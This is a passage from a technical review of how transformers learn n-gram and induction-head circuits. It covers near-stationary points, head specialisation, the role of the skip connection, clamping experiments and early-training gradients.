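Each term in the gradient is an error (prediction minus truth) times a sensitivity, which is how strongly the log-prediction responds to the weight. The gradient can therefore be zero even when the errors are large, as long as these products average to zero.

Suppose a long sequence ends in B, and B follows A half the time and C half the time. The next token is C with probability 0.8 after A B and 0.2 after C B. A model with only the nearest-token match gives C a probability of 0.5 after every B, so its error for C is −0.3 after A B and +0.3 after C B. If a change in a weight raises $\ln f(C)$ equally in both cases, the products of error and sensitivity cancel. For them not to cancel, the weight's effect must depend on the token before B. If the sensitivity were 1 after A B and 0 after C B,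 the average product would be −0.15, and gradient descent would increase the weight.

Varre and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Suppose the sensitivities depend only on the table and the last $k-1$ tokens. The older tokens then affect the gradient only through $p(s)$, so we can replace $p(s)$ with its average over those older tokens, which is the probability of $s$ given only the last $k-1$ tokens. If the model predicts exactly this probability, the gradient is zero.

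### Why the circuit meets the condition

In the hand-set bigram circuit, head 1 copies the token at lag 1 and head 2 is off. Changing only head 2's attention scores has no effect because its value matrix is zero. Changing only the value matrix has no effect because the second layer's weights for head 2's block are zero, and changing only those weights has no effect because the block is empty. The older-token match needs both a copy from head 2 and nonzero second-layer weights for that copy. Its effect depends on the product of these two strengths, so raising both from 0 to 0.01 gives a product of only 0.0001.

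The weights that make the nearest-token match affect the prediction, but the second layer puts almost all its attention on candidates that follow the same token, $x_T$, so the effect depends only on $x_T$ and the table. Other candidates contribute almost nothing because a position with almost no attention weight hardly responds to a small change in its score. In a softmax, the derivative of a position's weight $a$ with respect to its own score is $a(1-a)$, which is close to zero when $a$ is.

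In the main run, both heads attended to lag 1 at the bigram plateau, so head 2 was not off. Varre and colleagues extend the argument to this case by symmetry. The same softmax property also makes it hard for either head to move away from lag 1. At position 12 with $c=10$, a head at lag 1 gives each of the other positions a weight of about 0.00005, so a small increase in the score for lag 2 barely changes the head's attention.

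### The theorem and its limits

Varre and colleagues' main theorem puts a bound on the gradient when the weights are large but finite. Let $\theta_k$ be the weights of the $k$-gram circuit at scale $c$, for sequences of length $T$. Then

$$
\|\nabla L(\theta_k)\|=\sqrt c\;\mathbb E\,O\!\left(\big\|p(\cdot\mid x_{T-k+2},\dots,x_T)-\hat p_k\big\|^2\right)+O\!\left(T\sqrt c\,e^{-c}\right),
$$

where $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant times". The first term comes from counting. The $k$-gram estimator $\hat p_k$ uses a finite sequence, so it misses the true conditional probability by some amount. The second term comes from the soft attention, which leaves a little weight on the wrong positions. For $T=32$ the expression $T\sqrt c\,e^{-c}$ is 0.48 at $c=5$ and 0.005 at $c=10$, before the unknown constant.

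Both terms vanish if $T$ and $c$ grow together, which is why Varre and colleagues call these points near-stationary. They state that the counting error falls exponentially with $T$, but the mean squared error of a frequency count normally falls only in proportion to $1/T$. The points are still near-stationary at this slower rate, because the first term shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ if $c$ grows in proportion to $T$.

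The experiments are far from this limit. The bigram rule counts only about six observations, and a probability of 0.5 estimated from six independent observations has a standard error of 0.20. Varre and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear which estimator a transformer learns at finite length, let alone what it computes halfway through training. The theorem also leaves out weight decay and doesn't predict how long training stays near such a point. Varre and colleagues suggest that the curvature of the loss or the noise in the gradient eventually moves the weights away from it.

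Measurements of the gradient during training fit the theorem. In a run of the simplified model on trigram sequences of length 128, the gradient stayed small on the plateaus and spiked during the jumps between them. The loss can also stay flat while the gradient is large, if the weights bounce between the steep sides of a narrow valley. The small gradients on the plateaus make that explanation unlikely here.

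The main experiments used Adam, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a small gradient need not produce small steps. But when the average gradient is small compared with the random variation between batches, successive steps largely cancel, and the weights still make little progress.

The theorem applies to any $n$ and any vocabulary, and with $k=1$ it also covers the unigram plateau. Edelman and colleagues had already found evidence that the simpler unigram solution may delay the bigram one, but their theory covered only a single gradient step on bigram sequences with two tokens.

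### The same argument for the older token

Varre and colleagues note that the cancellation argument works for any division of the sequence into positions the model uses and the rest, so the model need not use the last tokens. For example, a model that matches only $x_{j-2}$ with $x_{T-1}$ can also be near-stationary, provided it predicts correctly given $x_{T-1}$.

This works only if the last position gets $x_{T-1}$ from a first-layer head, because the skip connection supplies only $x_T$. Varre and colleagues give explicit weights that do this with Nichani and colleagues' fixed-length arrangement. The two-head model can also do it at any length if head 1 copies at lag 1, head 2 copies at lag 2, and the second layer makes only the older comparison.

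Training could therefore slow down near either of two partial solutions, whose losses are about equal when the rows are drawn independently. The theorem explains the slowdown but does not determine which of the two solutions training will reach.

### Heads that share a token and then separate

It also doesn't explain why both heads in the main run moved to lag 1 before one moved to lag 2, instead of dividing the work from the start. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies how heads come to divide the work in a task that needs only one attention layer.

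In their main experiment, each token depends on the twelve tokens before it, in three groups of four. With tokens as one-hot vectors from a vocabulary of 50, the rule is

$$
x_t\sim\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{3}A_k\sum_{i\in I(k)}\tfrac14\,x_{t-i}\Big).
$$

The set $I(1)$ contains the nearest four places, $I(2)$ the middle four and $I(3)$ the oldest four. The matrix $A_k$ turns the average of the tokens in $I(k)$ into scores for the next token. Yüksel and colleagues drew three random orthogonal matrices, which all have the same overall size, and multiplied them by 28.9, 17 and 10. The nearest group therefore influences the next token most and the oldest group least.

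All sequences share the same matrices, so the model can store them in its weights and doesn't need a second layer to search for matching histories. Three heads are enough, one for each group. Each head uses attention to average its group's tokens and applies $A_k$ through its value matrix.

Yüksel and colleagues trained a standard one-block transformer with three heads on 9,000 such sequences and recorded where the heads attended:

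| Training step | Nearest four tokens (strongest) | Middle four | Oldest four (weakest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | even attention | even attention | even attention |
| 60 | all three heads | a little leftover attention | – |
| 300 | two heads | one head | – |
| 1,000 | one head | one head | one head |

The first part of training is called the competitive phase because all the heads learn from the same positions. In the cooperative phase that follows, the heads leave the shared group one at a time.

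The predictions changed in the same order. For comparison, Yüksel and colleagues trained models limited to the last four, eight or twelve tokens. The full model's predictions first came close to those of the four-token model, then the eight-token model, then the twelve-token model. So the heads learned to use a group's tokens at the same stage as they learned to attend to them.

The stages also appeared when every batch contained new sequences and when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced the Adam variant, so they don't depend on a small training set or on Adam. A two-block transformer behaved similarly, though its first stage was less distinct. Using less data cut training short, however, and with 600 sequences the model gave very little attention to the weakest group.

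### Fitting a stack of tables

To explain the two phases, Yüksel and colleagues simplified the problem further. Each group has a single position, tokens at different positions are uncorrelated, and the model predicts a vector instead of a probability, with squared error as the loss. The task then becomes tensor factorisation, writing a multi-way array of numbers as a sum of simple pieces.

The array here is a stack of tables, one for each earlier position. Each table records how the token at that position affects the output, and the tables of irrelevant positions are blank. A head has only one table of its own, its value matrix $V_k$. It adds this table to every position in the stack, scaled by its attention weight there. With $s_k$ for the head's list of attention weights, $e_k$ for the list with a 1 at the $k$-th relevant position and 0 elsewhere, and $\otimes$ for this scaled copying,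 the loss is

$$
L=\tfrac12\Big\|\sum_k A_k\otimes e_k-\sum_k V_k\otimes s_k\Big\|^2+\text{constant}.
$$

When training starts with even attention and all value matrices at zero, each head's table first moves towards the average of the whole stack, in which the strongest position has the largest share. The attention begins to shift only after that, and its pull towards a position grows with the square of that position's strength. In Yüksel and colleagues' simulations, each position was 1.7 times as strong as the next, so the pull towards it was 2.9 times as strong. As attention to the strongest position grows, the table improves for that position, which further increases the attention to it.

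All the heads go through this together because they start nearly alike and are trained on the same error. Yüksel and colleagues prove that if $h$ heads start exactly alike, with the strongest position at least level with the others, they all end up attending to that position and each supplies $1/h$ of its table. They also prove that heads with small initial differences stay close to this path for a limited time.

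What happens when one head leaves? At first its attention is almost entirely on the strongest position, where the softmax hardly responds. Its value matrix changes more easily, so the head starts to learn the second table while it still attends to the first position. This puts part of the second table in the wrong place. The other heads then learn the opposite of the unwanted part. If the departing head has the table $V'$ and still gives weight $a$ to the strongest position, the best table for each of the others is

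$$
V=\frac{1}{h-1}\big(A_1-a\,V'\big).
$$

Say there are three heads, the departing one has learned half of $A_2$, and $a=0.8$. The departing head then adds $0.4A_2$ at the wrong position, and each of the other two should contribute $-0.2A_2$ to cancel it. As the departing head's attention moves away, $a$ and the correction both fall to zero. The other two heads each end up with half of $A_1$.

The small attention model trained on the original task also showed these negative contributions. They support the theory better than the stages alone do, since many mechanisms could produce a staircase in the loss. The proof is less complete than the simulations because it treats the phases separately and, for the second phase, assumes that the departing head already leans towards the second position and never returns to the first.

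### From one layer to two

The attention maps from Varre and colleagues' main run follow the same pattern. The second layer may also compensate in a similar way. After one head leaves lag 1, a nearest-token match adds only $c$ to the second layer's score instead of $2c$, unless that layer gives the remaining copy more weight. The published maps show only the first layer, so we can't tell whether the second layer did this.

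The comparison is limited because a copied token can improve the prediction directly in the one-layer task, but in the n-gram task it helps only once the second layer compares it with something. The stages also don't require sharing, as the unformed heads in the ordinary transformer showed.

Yüksel and colleagues' result is harder to apply to the order in which the matches are learned. In their task, the model learned the groups in order of the strengths that the experimenters set, and it learned the most important group first even when that group was farthest back. In the n-gram task, neither lag is stronger on average, so strength doesn't explain why the model would learn lag 1 first.

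### Heads that separate by content

A model without lags goes through similar phases. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) considers sequences in which one token, at a random position, carries a signal and the others are pure noise. The model must return the signal token. Tokens are vectors of $D$ numbers, and the signal is a mixture of a few fixed directions whose strengths vary between sequences. Each head learns one vector and attends to the tokens that point along it, and the model averages the heads' outputs.

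For large $D$, a small set of equations describes the whole course of training. If the signal has a nonzero average, all the heads first turn towards it, in a time that does not depend on $D$. They then separate after a time proportional to $\ln D$. In a simulation with $D=10{,}000$, the two times were about 1 and 10, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps.

The logarithm comes from how the heads escape the shared solution, which is a saddle, a stationary point from which the loss falls in some directions. At the start, a head's alignment with any one direction is about $1/\sqrt D$, or 0.01 in this simulation. Near the saddle, the alignment grows by a constant factor per unit of time, so growing a hundredfold takes a time proportional to $\ln 100$. Alignment grows faster in directions where the signal varies more. Sagitova and colleagues therefore find that the heads learn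 the directions in order, from the largest variance to the smallest. They derive this for the beginning of the separation and rely on heuristic arguments and numerical solutions for the rest.

The heads end up with different roles from those in Yüksel and colleagues' task. With an ordinary softmax, each head learns a mixture of directions instead of a single one. With three directions and eight heads, the heads learned the different combinations of plus and minus signs. Because the model has only one attention layer and no skip connection, its results support the general idea of a shared phase followed by separation, but not any particular order of lags.

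In this model, directions of equal strength develop at the same time. If the n-gram task worked the same way, the two matches would form together. Yüksel and colleagues' model, however, learned one of three equally important groups first, with random differences at the start determining which. But the five seeds make chance a poor explanation for the order in the n-gram task, so something in the network or the task must give the nearest token an advantage before the heads separate.

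## What the skip connection supplies

The skip connection may be one source of this advantage. Varre and colleagues point out that it always supplies the last token, $x_T$, to the second layer. They conjecture that this makes matching $x_T$ with $x_{j-1}$ easier to learn than matching $x_{T-1}$ with $x_{j-2}$. They mention the idea in one sentence of their appendix and don't test it separately. Comparing their five seeds can't test it either, since all five models had the same skip connection.

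The circuit itself offers some support for the conjecture. The nearest-token match uses one copied token per comparison, while the older-token match uses two.

### Which tokens the second layer can compare

Because the model predicts one step ahead, a match at lag $l$ needs the token from $l$ places back at the candidate, but the token from $l-1$ places back at the last position. For the nearest token, $l-1$ is 0, so the last position needs only its own token, which the skip connection already supplies. For the older token, $l-1$ is 1, so a head has to supply $x_{T-1}$.

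Varre and colleagues don't list the possible cases, but they follow from their construction:

| Heads formed in layer 1 | Query at $T$ holds | Key at candidate $j$ holds | Useful comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x_T$ | $x_j$ | none |
| Lag 1 only | $x_T,\ x_{T-1}$ | $x_j,\ x_{j-1}$ | $x_T$ with $x_{j-1}$ |
| Lag 2 only | $x_T,\ x_{T-2}$ | $x_j,\ x_{j-2}$ | none |
| Lag 1 and lag 2 | $x_T,\ x_{T-1},\ x_{T-2}$ | $x_j,\ x_{j-1},\ x_{j-2}$ | $x_T$ with $x_{j-1}$, and $x_{T-1}$ with $x_{j-2}$ |

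The table leaves out heads that have not formed yet, which pass on only an average of the tokens so far.

Without a copying head, the second layer can compare the last token only with the candidate's own token. If the sequence ends in B, this finds the earlier Bs, but the model needs the tokens after them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that an induction head takes two layers because the final token and the token to copy have no information in common at first. *What One Cannot, Two Can* cites a proof that a model with one layer and one head can't solve the bigram task unless its internal vectors are exponentially longer than those of a two-layer model.

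A lone lag-2 head doesn't help either. The twelve-token sequence A B C B A A B C C B A B ends in B, and a lag-2 head copies a B to positions 4, 6, 9 and 12. These positions hold B, A, C and B, the tokens two places after a B, but the model needs the tokens directly after a B. To use the lag-2 copies properly, the second layer would have to search them for an A, the second-last token, but the last position has no copy of that A.

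With both heads, the second layer can match on either token alone or on both. If every head uses the same lag at all positions, an older-token match is possible only in this case.

So a lag-1 head can lower the loss on its own. If a head drifts towards lag 2 early in training, this doesn't lower the loss until another head begins to copy from lag 1.

Learning to match the nearest token also prepares the model to match the older one. The lag-1 head copies $x_{T-1}$ to the last position, where it has no use at first but is later needed to match the older token. The model then lacks only a lag-2 head and a second comparison. With a longer history, a model that already matches at lags 1 and 2 needs one more head to match at lag 3, while a model that matches only at lag 1 needs two. The conjecture therefore predicts that models learn to match tokens in order of lag. The loss curve from Varre and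 colleagues' run with a history of three tokens is compatible with this prediction but can't confirm it.

If a model learned the older-token match first, using two heads, it would already have all the copies it needs for the nearest-token match and would lack only a comparison in the second layer. The pause between learning the two matches might therefore be short, and a single snapshot per seed, taken on a plateau, could miss this stage.

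### Histories with gaps

Varre and colleagues discuss the extra copy in a more general setting, where a model matches any chosen set of lags instead of an unbroken run from lag 1. For each lag $h$ in the set, the candidates need a copy from lag $h$ and the last position needs one from lag $h-1$. If the set has no gaps, the heads that serve the candidates also serve the last position. A gap means that some copy is missing at the last position, and the model needs an additional head to supply it. For heads with a fixed lag, this gives the following counts:

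| Lags to match | Lags copied to the candidates | Lags copied to the last position | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 4 |

The older-token match alone takes as many heads as the full trigram rule.

The arrangement for sequences of one fixed length doesn't need the additional head because a single head can copy from lag 2 at every candidate and from lag 1 at the last position. Varre and colleagues' main model could in principle learn this arrangement, because its first-layer scores have a separate row for each position and the loss, as they define it, covers only the prediction at the last position.

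In that model, one head is enough for either match, so the head count overstates the difference between them. The older-token match still requires an additional copy. The head's last row has to converge to lag 1 while the other rows converge to lag 2. The last row matters much less for the nearest-token match, because its copy is used only to check position $T$ as one of 32 candidates.

Edelman and colleagues' trigram model can't use this arrangement. It encodes only the distance between positions and trains on its predictions at every position. Each position is both a query and a candidate, so a head can't treat the last one differently. The model also learned the nearest-token match first.

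Gaps can also make a task harder for other reasons. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) studied a different task, in which each token depends on a single earlier token, but the lag varies from one sequence to the next. All sequences share one transition table, so the model can store the table and only has to work out the lag. Their circuit has three layers. The first records at each position how well each possible lag explains the token there, the second gathers these records from the whole sequence, and the third copies the token at the lag that fits best.

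The second layer needs several heads to keep the records separate. Each record's slot depends on the earlier position it refers to. The lag-3 record at position 11 and the lag-4 record at position 12 both refer to position 8, so a head that adds them would mix them. For lags 1, 2 and 3, three heads are enough to use every record without mixing. For lags 1, 3 and 4, the construction needs four heads, as many as if lag 2 were also possible.

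These numbers agree with the table above, but partly by coincidence. For lags 1 and 3, the same kind of construction needs only two heads because records from neighbouring positions don't collide, whereas matching a history at those lags takes three. The heads are also in a different layer and do a different job. The result is therefore an analogy at best. It shows that a gap in the lags can use up a head, but it gives no direct evidence about what the older-token match requires.

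Head counts like these also depend on the construction. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion found that trained models with a single second-layer head did better than the single-head construction the researchers had designed, using a method they could not interpret. For models with feed-forward layers, such as the one-head circuit in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, the number of heads is a poor guide to which match is easier to learn. The conjecture is most convincing for attention-only models, where each copy has to come from a head.

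### Supplying the missing copy

Several experiments have given a model part of the circuit in advance and measured how this changed learning. The oldest comes from Olsson and colleagues, who wanted to know whether induction heads cause the sudden improvement in how well language models use their context. They changed the keys so that a position's key also contains the key of the token before it:

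$$
\tilde k_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.
$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ turns it into a share between 0 and 1. Olsson and colleagues call the resulting key a smeared key. When the share is close to 0, a candidate's key describes only the token before it, while its value still describes its own token. A single layer can then find the candidates that follow an earlier $x_T$ and copy them, without a previous-token head.

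Olsson and colleagues measured how much models used context by subtracting the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th. In ordinary models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Ordinary one-layer models never showed this rise, but smeared keys produced it in one-layer models and made it happen earlier in deeper ones.

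The experiment is good evidence that the need for a copy of $x_{j-1}$ at the candidate holds back the nearest-token match. The result also fits the table of available comparisons, since the query already had $x_T$ and needed no change. Smeared keys help only at lag 1. If the keys contained $k_{j-2}$ instead, a one-layer model still could not make the older-token match, because its query would lack $x_{T-1}$.

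In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) went further and supplied different parts of the circuit one at a time. Their sequences contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of the two characters. The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so the model had to find the earlier matching image and copy its label, which is a nearest-token match with images in place of letters.

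The model was a two-layer attention-only transformer. At first it learned only to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, accuracy rose quickly to almost 100%. To find out what caused the plateau, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, in which they fixed certain activations at their ideal values from the start of training and let the model learn the rest.

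They motivate the method with a small example in which three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ have to reproduce a fixed set of products:

$$
L=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j,k}\big(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*}-a_ib_jc_k\big)^2 .
$$

The starred numbers are the targets. When all three vectors start small, improving any one of them barely lowers the loss while the others remain small, so the loss plateaus. Fixing $c$ at its target shortens the plateau, and fixing both $b$ and $c$ removes it.

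In the transformer, Singh and colleagues concentrated on a single second-layer head and compared how long the rapid drop in the loss lasted:

| What they supplied | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| A first-layer head that attends to the previous token | a similar drop |
| That head's attention and its copy, kept separate from the position's own token | a sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 steps |
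| Everything needed to copy the label to the output | a short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Everything needed to find the matching image | a smooth decline without a plateau |

Supplying the attention alone made little difference, because the model still had to learn to copy the token and to read the copy in the second layer. Supplying the copy as well made the drop much sharper. It isn't clear how much of this effect came from the copy, since the same intervention also separated the copy from the position's own token. In an ordinary transformer the two are added together, and the second layer has to learn to take its query from one and its key from the other.

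Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts have to develop together: the first-layer copy, the comparison of query and key, and the copying of the result to the output. Only the first-layer copy clearly differs between the two matches in the n-gram task. Both matches test whether two letters of the same alphabet are equal, and both pass on the candidate's own token. In Varre and colleagues' simplified model, passing on the token isn't learned, since the second layer's value matrix is fixed. The older-token match needs two first-layer copies, one for the candidates and one for the last position. By the logic of the three-vector example, this extra unfinished part should delay the match.

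Singh and colleagues didn't train a model with this additional part. All the heads they supplied copied the previous token, and the last position's own token was available in every run. Their experiments show that missing copies can delay a match, as the conjecture assumes, but none of the experiments included a second match that could have developed first.

*Momentum Attention* (Maitra, 2026) also changes the query. It replaces each token's vector $u_t$ with $u_t+\gamma(u_t-u_{t-1})$ before computing queries and keys, but leaves the values unchanged. The last position's query then contains $x_{T-1]$ as well as $x_T$, and each candidate's key contains $x_{j-1}$ as well as $x_j$. On a task of recalling which item went with another, a one-layer model with this change reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 1.2%, or chance level, for an ordinary one-layer model.

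This model could not make the older-token match, because no key contained $x_{j-2}$. Maitra explains the improvement by the comparison of $x_{T-1}$ with $x_{j-1}$. But when those two agree, and $x_T$ agrees with $x_j$, the head has found the earlier occurrence of the last two tokens, not the token that followed it. The same change also lets the head compare $x_T$ with $x_{j-1}$, which does find the following token. (This comparison enters the score with a minus sign for positive $\gamma$, but the learned matrices can reverse that.) The improvement could therefore come entirely from the key side, as with smeared keys.

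Short convolutions and token shifts, which mix neighbouring tokens before attention, raise the same difficulty when they act on both queries and keys. Mixing each token with the one before it puts $x_{T-1}$ in the query but also $x_{j-1}$ in the keys, so the model can match the nearest token without a copying head. A test of the conjecture therefore has to change only the query.

### A direct test

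Such a test is easy to set up in Varre and colleagues' simplified model because it keeps the tokens in separate blocks. An experimenter can remove $x_T$ from the vector that the second layer uses to compute its query, or add a block containing $x_{T-1}$, while leaving the keys and values unchanged. Varre and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

There are four versions, depending on which of the two tokens the query gets for free:

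| Supplied to the query | Copies to learn for the nearest-token match | Copies to learn for the older-token match | First match if the conjecture is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_T$ (the usual model) | lag 1 at the candidates | lag 1 at the last position, lag 2 at the candidates | nearest |
| $x_T$ and $x_{T-1}$ | lag 1 at the candidates | lag 2 at the candidates | either |
| Neither | lag 0 at the last position, lag 1 at the candidates | lag 1 at the last position, lag 2 at the candidates | either |
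| $x_{T-1}$ | lag 0 at the last position, lag 1 at the candidates | lag 2 at the candidates | older |

A head at lag 0 attends from each position to itself, so it can replace what the skip connection no longer supplies. Two of the versions need heads at lags 0, 1 and 2 to make both matches. It would be best to give all four versions three heads, so that differences in the number of heads can't change the order. The first-layer scores should also depend only on the lag, because otherwise a single head could again behave differently at the last position.

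Supplying both tokens is the least disruptive change because it removes nothing from the model. If the skip connection is the only reason for the order, the nearest-token match should then come first in about half of the runs. With twenty seeds, the number of such runs would fall between 6 and 14 about 96% of the time. If the nearest-token match still came first in all twenty, the conjecture could not be the whole explanation.

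Supplying only $x_{T-1}$ would be a stronger test, because the conjecture predicts that the order would then reverse, and few other explanations do. If the order came from the data or from a position encoding that favours short lags, removing $x_T$ from the query would slow the nearest-token match but give no particular reason for the model to learn the older one first. An experimenter could also withhold $x_T$ for only the first part of training and then restore it. If the older-token match developed in the meantime, the order would depend on which tokens were available early in training.

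Testing the conjecture requires saving attention maps and second-layer weights at short intervals, because a stage with only the older-token match could be brief. Learning speed would not be enough, since removing a token from the query makes the task harder and will probably lengthen the plateaus whether or not the conjecture is right.

Another control would be to supply all the copies and train only the second layer. D'Angelo and colleagues came close to this when they fixed the copying heads and trained only the two match weights. If the rows of the transition table are independent, the conjecture gives no reason for either weight to grow first. If the nearest-token weight still grew well before the other, something other than the copying heads and the skip connection would have to be the cause.

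## How the learning signal for a match forms

The number of missing copies measures how much a model has to learn for each match, but gradient descent follows only the slope of the loss at the current weights. At the start of training there are no copies, because every head blends the tokens before it evenly. If models regularly learn the nearest-token match first, its weights should receive a larger gradient at this point than those of the older-token match. Several papers have worked out how such a gradient arises for a single match.

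### Two steps from zero weights

Edelman and colleagues reduced the two-layer circuit to two sets of numbers. The first layer has one weight $v_l$ for each lag, and a softmax turns these weights into $a_{jl}$, the share of attention that position $j$ gives to lag $l$. The second layer has a table $W$ with a score for every pair of tokens. Before the final softmax, the output for token $s$ is

$$
f_s=\sum_{j}\mathbf 1\{x_j=s\}\sum_{l=0}^{j-1}a_{jl}\,W_{x_T,\,x_{j-l}} .
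$$

Each candidate adds its score to the output for its own token. If all the attention is on lag 1 and $W$ is the identity matrix, the score is 1 when $x_{j-1}=x_T$ and 0 otherwise, so the output for each token is the number of times it followed an earlier occurrence of the last token.

The paper's Proposition 3.1 follows two steps of gradient descent from $W=0$ and $v=0$, with the gradient averaged over all possible sequences. The lag weights don't change on the first step. The first layer affects the output only through $W$, so while $W$ is zero, it makes no difference where the first layer attends. The same would be true if every entry of $W$ held the same number, because all tokens would then get the same score. The first layer gets a learning signal only when $W$ scores some pairs of tokens higher than others.

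$W$ itself has a gradient from the beginning. With even attention, each position holds roughly the token frequencies of the sequence. For two tokens and a given transition table $P$, this gives

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ab}}\approx T\,\pi_a\pi_b\Big(\tfrac12-\sum_s P_{as}\pi_s\Big),
$$

where $\pi_s$ is the long-run frequency of token $s$ and $P_{as}$ is the probability that $s$ follows $a$. The sum is above ½ when the tokens that are common overall are also the likely ones after $a$, and gradient descent then raises $W_{ab}$. Averaged over random tables, the gradient is about $-0.045\,T$ if $a$ and $b$ are the same token and $-0.011\,T$ if they differ. After one step, $W$ is therefore a mixture of 0.034 parts identity matrix and 0.011 parts of a table of ones. The second layer has begun to match equal tokens.

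At this point the signal comes from token frequencies, not from which token follows which. The factor $\pi_a^2$ is largest in sequences dominated by $a$, where predicting $a$ works well, while $\pi_a\pi_b$ is largest when $a$ and $b$ are equally common and their frequencies don't help with prediction. If all tokens are equally common in every sequence, the leading term of the gradient vanishes.

That makes one experiment harder to explain. Edelman and colleagues also trained full transformers on sequences in which all tokens were equally common in the long run, and these models learned faster than models whose training data included sequences with informative token frequencies. The faster models must have gotten the identity part from another source, perhaps their random starting weights or the smaller terms that the approximation leaves out.

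On the second step the lag weights start to move. Their gradient is approximately

$$
\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_l}\approx A\,\ln T\sum_{u,s}\pi_u^2\,P_{us}\big(\pi_s-(P^l)_{us}\big),
$$

where $A$ is the size of the identity part and $(P^l)_{us}$ is the probability of finding $s$ exactly $l$ places after $u$. The bracket is zero if a token has no influence on the token $l$ places later. For two tokens, the sum has these averages over random tables:

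| Lag | Average of the sum | Effect of the step on the lag's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.011 | small increase |
| 1 | −0.034 | largest increase |
| 2 | +0.002 | slight decrease |
| 3 | −0.014 | small increase |

The proof gives the first three values, and the fourth follows from the same formula. Edelman and colleagues show that the average is at most 0.025 in absolute value from lag 3 on, so no other lag has a larger average than lag 1.

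The factor $\ln T$ comes from attention being spread evenly over the lags. At position $j$, each lag has $1/j$ of the attention, so a small change in one lag's weight shifts the blend by about $1/j$. Summed over the sequence, these shares come to about $\ln T$, whereas the gradient for $W$ grows in proportion to $T$. For 100 tokens, $\ln T$ is about 4.6, while $T$ is 100. The first layer therefore learns only after the second, and from a weaker signal, which fits the slow second phase of training.

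The exact zero on the first step depends on the starting weights. In an earlier version of the paper, Edelman and colleagues started both layers at a small positive constant and left out the first layer's softmax. With this setup, the lag weights did move on the first step, but mostly towards lag 0, the position itself. Lag 1 overtook lag 0 only on the second step, once $W$ had begun to favour equal tokens.

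### How the gradient finds the right position

Nichani and colleagues have a more general result for sequences in which each token depends on at most one earlier token, called its parent, which can be at any distance. They start with even attention in the first layer and set the second layer's comparison table to $\beta_0$ times the identity, where $\beta_0$ is a small positive number, so the second layer weakly matches equal tokens from the start. They train the first layer to completion before changing the second.

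Apart from the softmax's own derivative and a small error, the push on the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is proportional to $\beta_0\,g_{ij}$, with

$$
g_{ij}=\mathbb E\sum_{s,s'}\frac{P_{ss'}}{\pi_{s'}}\,\Pr(x_j=s,\;x_i=s')-1 .
$$

The fraction is above 1 when $s'$ is more common after $s$ than it is overall. So $g_{ij}$ is large when the tokens at $j$ and $i$ tend to look like a typical parent and child. With $\beta_0=0$ there would be no learning signal, for the same reason as in the minimal model.

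If $j$ is the parent of $i$, then $g_{ij}$ is exactly the chi-squared mutual information between the two positions, averaged over tables. This is a measure of dependence:

$$
I_{\chi^2}(x_i;x_j)=\sum_{s,s'}\frac{\Pr(x_j=s,\;x_i=s')^2}{\pi_s\,\pi_{s'}}-1 .
$$

The information two tokens share is zero when they are independent. For any earlier position $j$ other than the parent, Nichani and colleagues prove that $g_{ij}$ is at most the average of the information $x_i$ shares with its parent and the information it shares with $x_j$. Any influence between $x_j$ and $x_i$ has to pass through the parent, where information can be lost but not gained (the data processing inequality). The second quantity is therefore smaller than the first, so the parent gets the strongest learning signal. Its score grows fastest until it has nearly all the attention.

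By this argument, the head moves to the lag of the parent, the token that the current one depends on, however far back that token is. In an ordinary Markov chain the parent is the token just before, so the head moves to lag 1. If every token depended on the one three places back instead, the head would move to lag 3.

In the trigram task, each token has two parents. Neither parent passes on all of the other's influence, so the inequality doesn't rank them, and how informative each lag is depends on how the program draws the tables. Nichani and colleagues don't analyse training with several parents, because that would require dividing the parents among several heads.

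In *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024), Chen, Sheen and colleagues prove that training on n-gram sequences produces a generalized induction head, which compares a selected set of earlier tokens. A modified chi-squared criterion determines the set by weighing the information in it against the complexity of using it. But as Varre and colleagues point out, the proof assumes that the model is trained in three separate stages and that different heads are given different tokens from the start. The criterion therefore identifies the tokens that the finished model uses, but not the match that an ordinary model would learn first.

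### A temporary pull towards odd lags

In a minimal model, Edelman and colleagues found that the weights for lags 3, 5 and so on grew along with the weight for lag 1, although only lag 1 is useful, while the weights for even lags stayed lower. They linked this alternating pattern to the eigenvalues of the transition table. If the learning signal simply followed mutual information, it would decline steadily with distance in a Markov chain.

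A symmetric chain with two tokens shows the mechanism. The paper doesn't include this case, but it follows from the paper's formula. Suppose each token is the same as the previous one with probability $(1+r)/2$ and different with probability $(1-r)/2$, where $r$ is the table's second eigenvalue. When $r$ is near 1, the sequence consists of long runs (A A A A). When $r$ is near −1, it alternates (A B A B), and when $r$ is 0, the tokens are independent. The probability that the token $l$ steps later is the same is $(1+r^l)/2$.

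Both tokens are equally common, so $\pi_s=\tfrac12$, and the second-step sum reduces to $-r^{l+1}/4$. The formula of Nichani and colleagues gives $g=r^{l+1}$, so the two analyses agree up to a constant factor. The mutual information between tokens $l$ places apart is $r^{2l}$. If the program draws $r$ uniformly between −1 and 1, the averages are:

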